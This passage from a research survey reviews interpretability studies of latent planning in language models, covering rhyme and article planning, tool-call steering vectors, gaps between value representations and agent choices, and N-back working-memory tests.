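The DRC shows that rewards alone can produce a planner in a network whose designers did not build one in. Researchers looking for a planner in Search-R1 could follow Bush and colleagues' procedure, but they should test ordinary tasks as well as specially designed ones, since interventions on hard Sokoban levels often failed.

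## Planning ahead inside language models

Researchers can look for plans in a language model using rhyming poetry, much as they did using the board in Sokoban. The second line of a couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first line. If a model chooses that word in advance, its activations should contain some trace of it before the second line begins.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Sparse features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance, rather than writing most of the line and only then searching for a rhyme that made sense.

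When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words in the line changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for unrelated words such as "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, swapping the features had an effect only at the line break.

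The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because Claude Haiku's weights are private. Claude Haiku is also a general chat model, and writing a couplet involves no tools or actions.

### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, which is planning a model does in its activations without writing it out as text.

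- *Forward planning:* the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word later, beyond the very next token.
- *Backward planning:* the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

The carrot poem meets both conditions because the "rabbit" features influenced the last word and the phrase leading up to it. Many earlier studies tested only whether a probe could predict future words. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could probably predict several future numbers from a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model only needs to add two each time. It may never use a later number, such as 10, to choose the numbers before it.

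A model can plan forward without planning backward. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it has not chosen that word by working backward from the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a published claim that relied on probes. Models read the first sentence of a story and wrote a second sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. No model switched to the new animal in more than 10% of cases. The rest of the prompt may have contained a backup copy of the choice,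 but the activations the probe read did not reliably control it.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Their main task requires the model to work back one word from a planned noun. The model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun. A completed example about a biologist comes first to show the model what kind of answer to give.

To trace the computation, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder reads the input to one of the model's MLP blocks and predicts the block's output from a small number of active features. The researchers can then calculate how strongly each feature directly affects later features and the output. In Qwen-3-14B, the circuit works roughly as follows:

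1. The description activates features for accountants at the final word, "is".
2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters.
3. Those features in turn activate others that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for "a" and "an" because 77% of the 458 test items need "a". Recall for "an" is the share of items needing "an" for which the model chooses it.

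| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Planning features active when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero, because they always choose "a" | Few |
| 4B and 8B | Intermediate, rising with size | Far more when the model is right than when it is wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% | Many in both cases |

The smaller models could often work out the noun, but their main difficulty was using it to choose the article before it. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smallest models produced the intended noun fairly often. In a similar task about counting animals, small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

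Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features to zero, which made models less likely to choose "an" where they had previously chosen it correctly. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance on items where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect on items that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

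The planning features affect the output largely through later features, such as the ones that promote "an". The researchers tested this because the accountant feature might just happen to push the output directly towards "an", which would be a simpler explanation of the earlier results. They changed the planning features again but froze all the other features, which blocked any indirect effect. The effects became much smaller, and boosting the planning features now did harm as often as good.

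The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. That explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog", and the planning features had similar effects on the choice between "is" and "are". But the method worked badly in Spanish, where recall of the feminine article "la" never exceeded 60%, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect.

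### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen's results for poetry were weaker. Qwen-3-14B completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and boosted the features for another couplet's rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the steered model complete both. If the model had planned the steered line around the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme more likely than the original line did. The model was about equally likely to produce the rhyme from either line, so steering had changed the earlier words without making them noticeably better suited to it.

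The circuits suggest why. In most couplets, the model writes much of the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then cause attention heads to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Some circuits contain a feature for a particular word slightly before the model writes it, such as a feature for "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in fragments of children's stories, Qwen-3-14B produced a coherent passage that led up to the word in only about 10% of cases.

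In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to find the position from which models read the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much more accurately from the line break than from the words that followed.

They then patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first lines ended in "fright" and "fear". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

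| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. Patching a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines, although with only five prompt pairs the plausible range is 48 to 78%. Control of the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carry most of the information between these positions, and patching only the path through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines.

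These results do not fit a simple link between planning and size, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but did not use the line break. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme. The five heads may copy the sound of the first line to a new position without choosing a word or shaping the line towards it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are much more positive, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present from 1 billion parameters upwards. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average activations for one rhyme from those for the other. Adding the difference at the end of a couplet's first line changed the rhyme of the second line. In one example, Gemma-2-9B's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

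The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues often steered the model at the last word of the first line, which sets the sound the second line has to match. Changing the activations there is rather like changing the first line. A model that retrieved the sound only when producing the rhyming word could respond in the same way.

Their second test is better evidence of backward planning. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the models fill it in without seeing the first line. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for instance, a model might supply "trick" again. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words favoured it. Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test, which was whether steering towards a new rhyme produced a line better suited to it. A slight bias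 in the last few words could be enough to affect the fill-in test but too weak to show up in Hanna and Ameisen's.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting a rhyme word's feature there made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem identical except for its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends and does not claim to refute it.

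### How far ahead, and how many options

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measures two other aspects of planning. The planning horizon is how far ahead a model's activations carry information about its output. Branch awareness means keeping information about valid alternatives that the model does not choose.

They trained small GPT-style models from scratch, without reinforcement learning. Some learned to predict the next token, and others learned to predict several future tokens at once. A separate network compressed the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and the researchers did the same for the model's state at each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes:

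I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum covers every pair of codes *a* and *b*. Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. Suppose each variable has two equally common codes. If the codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if they match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's information about later output had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. When the researchers gave models a shuffled list of connections between numbered points and had them write a path from start to goal, the information stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, the prompt activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they might if the model worked backward from the goal.

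As with counting in twos, this could happen without a plan, because the map largely determines the later points. The test of branch awareness helps address this. Each map contained two correct paths and an incorrect one, with no intermediate points in common. For problems a model solved, the researchers compared how much information it had about the correct path it did not take with how much it had about the incorrect path. A ratio above 1 means it had more information about the correct alternative.

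| Training and path length | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, short paths | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens, short paths | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token, long paths | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens, long paths | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore distinguished valid paths from invalid ones before writing an answer, though much less clearly when the paths were long. Training models to predict several future tokens helped only with long paths.

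Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that small models carried information several steps ahead when their task required it, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found that planning emerged only in larger models. Both findings can be true if planning depends on the training task as well as on model size, as Hanna and Ameisen believe it does. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not establish forward or backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it.

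### A planned word is not a planner

The accountant features pass the readout and predicted-change tests for a functional part when the model has to choose "an". But they seem to represent accountants in general, whether or not the model plans to use the word. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The planning depends on how the rest of the circuit uses the feature.

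That circuit is not a general planner either. The mechanisms for articles and rhymes differ, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, learning the common and useful cases first. "Planned word" is a reasonable name for what the accountant feature represents in this task, but "planner" would imply a reusable part, and the experiments found none. Choosing a noun one word early is also much simpler than planning a research task, where an agent must order its actions and revise them as results arrive. The Sokoban network's plans are closer to this kind of planning because they cover many moves.

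Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning. In ordinary pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the noun, so it does not have to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own output could create more pressure to plan, because a bad early choice would then affect what follows. They did not test this. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models gave mixed results. The base models were slightly better at "a" and "an", while the tuned models were much better at "is" and "are".

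### Plans over many agent steps

An agent can write out a long plan as text. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a single model to write a short forecast of what may happen next and an estimate of whether its current plan will succeed. Agents trained on the format alone learned to write text that looked like forecasts, but their predictions were not reliably accurate.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a many-step test of plans that remain in the activations. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B read a text map of a maze, reasoned, and moved one square at a time towards a goal. OpenAI had trained the model partly with reinforcement learning, though not for this task.

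A probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, using activations from either just before or just after the agent's reasoning. Its accuracy on the first move was 41.5% before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Accuracy was much lower for longer sequences, at best 7.3% for the first five moves and 3.8% for the first seven, both from activations before reasoning. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode from the activations but later moves harder.

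Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route. But routes often continue in the same direction, which makes this baseline easy to beat. Another probe could roughly locate the agent and the goal, and a general heading might be enough to predict a few moves without a detailed plan.

Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from maps where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's choice of move only when they patched all layers at once, either at the map or just before the move. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. These experiments altered the agent's information about the map and did not target the sequence of moves that the probe had decoded, so it is still unknown whether that sequence guides the agent. A direct test would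 change several planned moves and check whether the agent follows the new route, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

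## Tool-call decisions and action values inside language agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether information in an agent's activations guides decisions smaller than choosing a route through a maze. Researchers found a direction in the activations that largely controls whether the model calls a tool. The activations also contained accurate information about which of several actions was better, but the agents often chose a worse one. Both studies used general chat models without training them on the tasks, so neither tests an agent trained on outcomes, such as Search-R1.

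### Finding the tool-call vector

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. This model opens every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it will call a tool or reply in ordinary text.

To isolate the decision to call a tool, Gong and colleagues collected 500 pairs of prompts from programming tasks that were almost identical but led to different choices. One prompt in each pair had an execution verb such as "write" or "build", and the other had an analysis verb such as "discuss" or "review" in its place. For example, a model with a tool for writing files calls the tool when asked to "save" a function in a file, but replies with text when asked to "explore" the same function. They excluded pairs in which the verb didn't change the decision.

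They then patched activations from the execution prompt into a run on the paired analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. Patching worked best at the verb in early layers and, in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its response. At layer 24 of 36, patching this last position made the model open a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

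The tool-call vector, μ, is the average difference between the two prompts at this point:

μ = average of [h(execution prompt) − h(analysis prompt)]

Here h is the residual stream at layer 24, and the average is taken over 300 pairs. On the other 200 pairs, adding μ to the analysis prompts always produced a tool call, and subtracting it from the execution prompts always prevented one. Adding μ raised the model's score for the call marker from 25.1 to 32.5, close to its usual 32.3 on execution prompts.

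### Other tools and longer conversations

The vector might have captured only the difference between writing code and discussing it, so Gong and colleagues tested it on other tasks. They rescaled it for web search, SQL database queries and email, but left it unchanged for τ²-Bench, where the customer-service conversations were 5,400 to 15,700 tokens long and the agent had 16 to 43 tools available. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, with random vectors of the same length for comparison. The random-vector results for coding come from a separate set of prompts.

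| Prompts | Text turned into calls by adding μ | Same, random vector | Calls stopped by subtracting μ | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 18.7 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Web search, SQL and email | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| τ²-Bench | 70.0 | 0 | 36.7 | 1.5 |

The τ²-Bench results are the most relevant to agents because the model was partway through a task. Removing the vector had a clear effect there, but the model still made almost two thirds of the calls. Something else in the conversation may also have led the model to call tools, or a vector taken from coding prompts may capture only part of the signal.

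Gong and colleagues repeated the work on six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, finding a separate vector for each. The results were uneven. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, subtracting the vector stopped 88.4% of calls on τ²-Bench, but adding it turned only 7.5% of text replies into calls. All these tests measured only the first token, so they do not show whether the extra calls used a suitable tool or helped with the task.

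### A tendency to call that the prompt sets up

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt already makes the model inclined to call the tool, and that verbs like "discuss" suppress this tendency more than verbs like "write" create it.

They showed this by removing parts of the scaffold's prompt, which contains role instructions, tool descriptions, and a template for writing a tool call. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B starts a tool call. The neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" and "process".

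| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the template | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Without the tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With the template alone, the model almost always opened a tool call, even though the prompt described no tool. The tool descriptions made it more selective. The near-zero probability of a call without the template is less surprising, because the template contains the marker whose probability the researchers measured. The tendency also depends on having a task, since the model made no calls in response to greetings or unrelated questions.

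To find what suppresses the calls, Gong and colleagues used transcoders to break down the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into features. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between prompts as features that were more active on execution prompts. Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off five random suppressing ones from the same layers resulted in a rate of 2.5%. The five strong features therefore cause some of the suppression, but most analysis prompts still got a text reply with them off.

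The effect of a verb also depends on which tool is available, so the model has no fixed list of verbs that lead to calls. When the model had a file-writing tool, it called the tool for 100% of "write" requests and 4% of "review" requests. When it had a tool for submitting reviews, it called that tool for 34% of "write" requests and 100% of "review" requests.

### How far the label "controller" fits

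The tool-call vector does well on the predicted-change test for a functional part, and fairly well on reuse. Separability is less certain, because the experiments did not measure what else the vector changes. The vector also seems only to carry the decision, which earlier layers compute from the prompt and later layers turn into the marker.

Gong and colleagues also looked for a small circuit behind the decision. They found 18 components whose activations reproduced almost all of the difference between the two prompts, but random sets of the same size reproduced about 98% of it. Replacing the 18 components' outputs in a normal run removed only about 60% of the difference. The computation therefore appears widely spread, even though its result is concentrated in one direction at layer 24.

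"Controller" also suggests a broader job than this vector has, because CoALA's decision loop chooses among many kinds of action, while the vector affects only whether a reply opens with a tool call. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool the model then chooses. They averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool and subtracted one tool's average from another's. Adding this difference switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of pairs, depending on which of the eight models they tested.

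At the last layer, the difference vector worked no better than making the model write the first token of the tool's name, so this result shows little about how the model chooses. But in the middle layers of three models, the difference vector switched more calls than a vector that only promoted the name. These models therefore seem to represent some of the choice before they prepare to write the name. Together, the two studies support a switch for calling tools and separate signals for particular tools, which is a narrower claim than saying the models have a general controller.

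The scaffold does part of the controlling too, since someone who changes the prompt's template may change the decision without touching the weights.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found a related dependence in a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 32.6% of its actions, the agent tried to use something that was not in its list of valid actions, such as a search box missing from the page. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of these errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions. Changing selected attention heads and MLP blocks corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. The steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, so a direction that controls the agent effectively in one scaffold may not be a stable part of the agent.

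### Needing a tool and calling one

A good controller would call a tool when the model needs it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool as necessary if a model answered a question wrongly at least once in ten attempts without it. The paper tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic, the models' decisions did not match this measure for 26.5 to 54.0% of questions. Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator when it did not need it, while the two Llama models mostly failed to call it when they needed it.

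Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both were often accurate, but in late layers their directions were nearly at right angles at the last token before the reply. Moving the activations along one direction would therefore barely change the other probe's output. Cheng and colleagues also followed individual questions and traced most of the errors to cases where the first probe was right about the need for a tool but the model did not act accordingly.

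In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with six models. Their probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The added code that connects the probe's reading to the model's behaviour is part of the controller in this system.

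The word "know" in the title may be too strong, because a probe could learn that problems with long numbers usually need a calculator even if the model has no internal estimate of its own ability. Sun, Liu and colleagues' probe also worked well among tasks of the same difficulty level, which makes this explanation less likely, but each level still mixed many types of task.

Interventions on a probe can also be misleading. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used sparse features in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict whether a tool was needed. They then removed important features and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. As they point out, this tests the monitoring system, not whether the features control the model's tool calls.

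### Action values and the agent's choices

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and then continues as usual:

Q(s, a) = E[R | state s, action a, then policy π]

An agent with an evaluator in CoALA's sense would estimate something like this for each option and use the estimates to choose. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

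In Luo and colleagues' first task, the agent had to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The prompt also listed every square it had already discovered. The value of a move in this task was the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal, treating undiscovered squares as passable. If going up would leave four steps and going right would leave six, the values are −4 and −6, so going up is better. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

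The second task was WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent searches for a product that matches an instruction. The value of clicking a product has no simple formula, so the researchers estimated it by letting the agent continue 40 times from each click and averaging the final rewards. They then used a probe to predict which product in a pair had the higher average.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which only the probe or only the agent picked the better action.

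| Model | Grid: only probe right | Grid: only agent right | WebShop: only probe right | WebShop: only agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 1.8 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5 | 0.1 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 9.5 |

On the grid, the probes were right at least 97.9% of the time, so almost all the agents' mistakes came at points where the probe was right. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. Many of the mistakes came in loops where the agent moved back and forth between the same squares. In WebShop, the agents picked the better of two products in only 49 to 55% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing.

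### Why steering along the probe's direction did little

If the probe reads the value correctly, pushing the activations along its direction might seem a natural way to improve the agent's choice. An invented example shows why this can fail. Suppose the activations contain two numbers:

x₁ = v + n

x₂ = n

Here v is positive when going left is better, and n is a habit unrelated to value. The agent goes left if x₁ + x₂ is above zero. If v is 1 and n is −1, then x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1. A probe can recover v perfectly by computing x₁ − x₂, which gives 1. But the agent adds x₁ and x₂, gets −1, and goes right even though left is better.

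The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by 2 adds 1 to x₁ and subtracts 1 from x₂. The sum the agent uses stays at −1, so the agent still goes right. If v itself rose by 2, only x₁ would change. It would rise by 2, the sum would become 1, and the agent would go left. The best direction for reading a quantity can therefore differ from the direction in which the activations move when that quantity changes.

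Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), learns the second pattern from examples. On the grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one square was either free or blocked. They recorded the change in the probe's predicted values, Δv, and the change in activations, Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B Δv

To make the agent prefer another move, they multiplied B by the desired change in values and added the result to the activations. In WebShop, they used differences between pairs of products instead.

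Steering along the probe's direction had little effect at its original strength. When Luo and colleagues made the change as large as NVT's, steering increased the preference for the better action in some layers, but not consistently across tasks. The small size of the original change therefore only partly explains why it failed. NVT worked more consistently, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size, and versions of NVT with scrambled data or coordinates, did not reliably reproduce this pattern.

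They then ran a complete system in which a probe picked the better action and NVT pushed the agent towards it.

| Model | Grid success, before and after | WebShop reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The smaller grid improvements could be due to chance, because the test used only 100 maps. The program also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the valid move that the probe rated highest. Some of the grid improvement may come from this rule rather than NVT.

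It is also unclear whether NVT changes the agent's estimate of value. Marking a square as blocked changes both the distances to the goal and the agent's representation of that square. The learned edit may partly encode the presence of a wall, and a simple tendency to avoid walls could then produce the better move.

### Whether the probe computes the value itself

Luo and colleagues trained the probe on correct values, so it may have learned to estimate them from other information in the activations, such as the positions of the agent, the goal and a few walls, even if the model never computed the values itself. Such information was available, since another probe could recover the agent's entire known map correctly in 72 to 80% of cases.

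Luo and colleagues partly address this by looking at squares where an obstacle forces a detour. There, a probe trained to predict the distance from every square did much better than a formula that ignores obstacles. The probe therefore uses more than the straight-line layout, but it could still be adding a correction for each nearby wall. Luo and colleagues compared their probes only with simple rules based on distance or, in WebShop, on matching words. A stronger control would give the same kind of probe the raw map, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, and check how much worse it performed.

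Results on tool choice suggest that a text-only control matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a separate text model, given only the user's request, could predict the correct tool about as well as a probe of the agent's activations. A successful probe may therefore reflect what the request is about, without revealing anything the agent has worked out.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses a different objection, that a probe may capture only part of a richer representation that governs the action. Its main reply is that the gap also appears when models state their beliefs in words, without a probe. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, give three examples from GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world, where the model chose to move in a direction but, when asked, correctly reported that it was blocked. Such reports are stronger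 evidence than probe results that the model had access to the fact, although asking about a wall may lead a model to work out something that it ignores when choosing a move.

Even if the probe itself calculates the value, the agents still had the necessary information and often chose badly. But the reason would be that they lack an evaluator, rather than that they have one they don't use when deciding. Better steering from value to action would therefore not supply the missing evaluation.

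### How far the label "evaluator" fits

The value signal passes a basic readout test, but altering it along the probe's direction does poorly at producing the predicted change. NVT shows that activity associated with value can influence choices, so it is too strong to say the agent does not use the signal. NVT does not establish that a separate component compares actions, and each task needed its own probe and NVT matrix, so "value information" is a safer name for the signal than "evaluator".

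Some evaluation may take place later, in the model's written reasoning. Luo and colleagues recorded activations before any reasoning began, and the two Qwen models had no dedicated reasoning mode. In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before moving, and its actions then agreed better with the beliefs and preferences the researchers had estimated. A probe's accuracy at locating the agent, however, fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after.

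Changing the text also affected the action more than editing the activations did. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice switched its preferred move in 62.5% of cases where the eventual move already had a probability of at least 95%, and in every case where that probability was below 70%. Steering the activations near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over twelve tokens raised this to 20.8%. Okcu and colleagues warn that their failed edits do not prove that the model does not use the information, since another layer or type of edit might work.

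Reinforcement learning on whole tasks could strengthen the link between value information and action, because an agent that acts on what it has observed should earn more reward. It could just as well teach the agent useful habits that don't require estimating value. These studies cannot show which happens because they did not compare the same model before and after such training.

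## Working memory tested with the N-back task

Agent frameworks use "working memory" to mean the information available for the current decision, but psychologists mean the limited ability to hold a few items in mind and use them. Most people can repeat only about seven digits, and on harder memory tasks they do worse as the number of items grows.

Like people, language models do worse as the memory load grows, and they make some of the same mistakes. The psychological sense of working memory still seems a poor fit for a transformer, because everything in the context window stays there and attention can reach any earlier position directly. The errors must therefore come from how the model retrieves and uses items.

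### A 2-back sequence with a lure

In the N-back task, a participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Here is a short 2-back sequence:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | K | R | T | B | R | B |
| Letter two back | none | none | K | R | T | B |
| Match? | – | – | no | no | no | yes |

At position 5, the participant has to compare R with the T at position 3, so the answer is no. The R three positions back is a lure, a copy of the current letter at the wrong distance. Someone who answers "match" has remembered the letter but confused its position.

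*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Dongyu Gong, 2026) tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families on the task, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. These are general pretrained models, not agents trained with reinforcement learning. Each sequence had 24 letters and four lures. The prompt showed the correct answers for all earlier letters, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers. Each answer had to be a single token.

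Gong measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that recognises 81% of matches and wrongly answers "match" to 23% of non-matches has a d′ of 0.88 − (−0.74), or 1.62. Guessing and always answering "no match" both give a d′ of zero.

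The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. In the 2-back task, the models wrongly answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures that were one position off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

A low score can also mean that a model is doing the wrong task. Gong et al. (2024) concluded that GPT-3.5 had a working memory capacity of about three items, but in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) found another explanation for part of the decline in scores as N increases. When they gave Qwen-1.5-14B 2-back instructions, it named the correct earlier letter only 9% of the time because it was consistently doing 1-back. Gemma-2-27B began correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. Llama-3.1-70B did the instructed task and named the correct letter 99% of the time at 2-back, but only 57% at 10-back.

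Gong checked for this problem by finding the distance that best explained each model's answers. That distance differed from N in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or beyond. Misunderstanding the task therefore cannot explain most of the decline Gong found.

### Two explanations for the errors

An attention head computes its weights from a score for each position:

weight of position j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

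Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that spread-out attention causes the memory limit. On this precision account, the model errs because it reads partly from the wrong position. For example, if the target has an attention score of 3, its two neighbours score 2 each and the rest are negligible, the target gets 58% of the weight and each neighbour gets 21%. If the account is right, sharper attention should help. Dividing all the scores by 0.67 would raise the target's share to 69%.

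According to the interference account, attention finds the right item, but the content of other items corrupts the decision. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models encode several items in overlapping representations, so they have to suppress the irrelevant items to recall the target. Suppressing some of the information about the items' content improved performance.

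The precision and interference accounts both predict lure errors, but only the precision account predicts that attention will be off the target when the model errs. Under the interference account, attention should be on the target even then, and removing the competing content should reduce errors more than sharpening attention.

### Where the answer goes wrong

To find the attention heads that do the task, Gong took pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter and patched one head's output at a time from one run into the other. One head usually mattered far more than the rest. At 2-back, patching that head alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

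Gong then examined misses, which are true matches that a model reported as non-matches. The five most important heads counted as finding the target if they gave it at least as much attention as either neighbour. In the median model, they failed to find it on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On about half of misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already favoured the wrong answer. On most of the others, their output favoured the right answer, but later layers lost it.

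The pattern is weaker in the largest model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. The figures for GPT-2 Large were similar, and Gong excluded that model from the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three positions. The five heads may contribute less to the task in Qwen2.5-14B, but the attention evidence is still least clear in the model closest in size to current agents.

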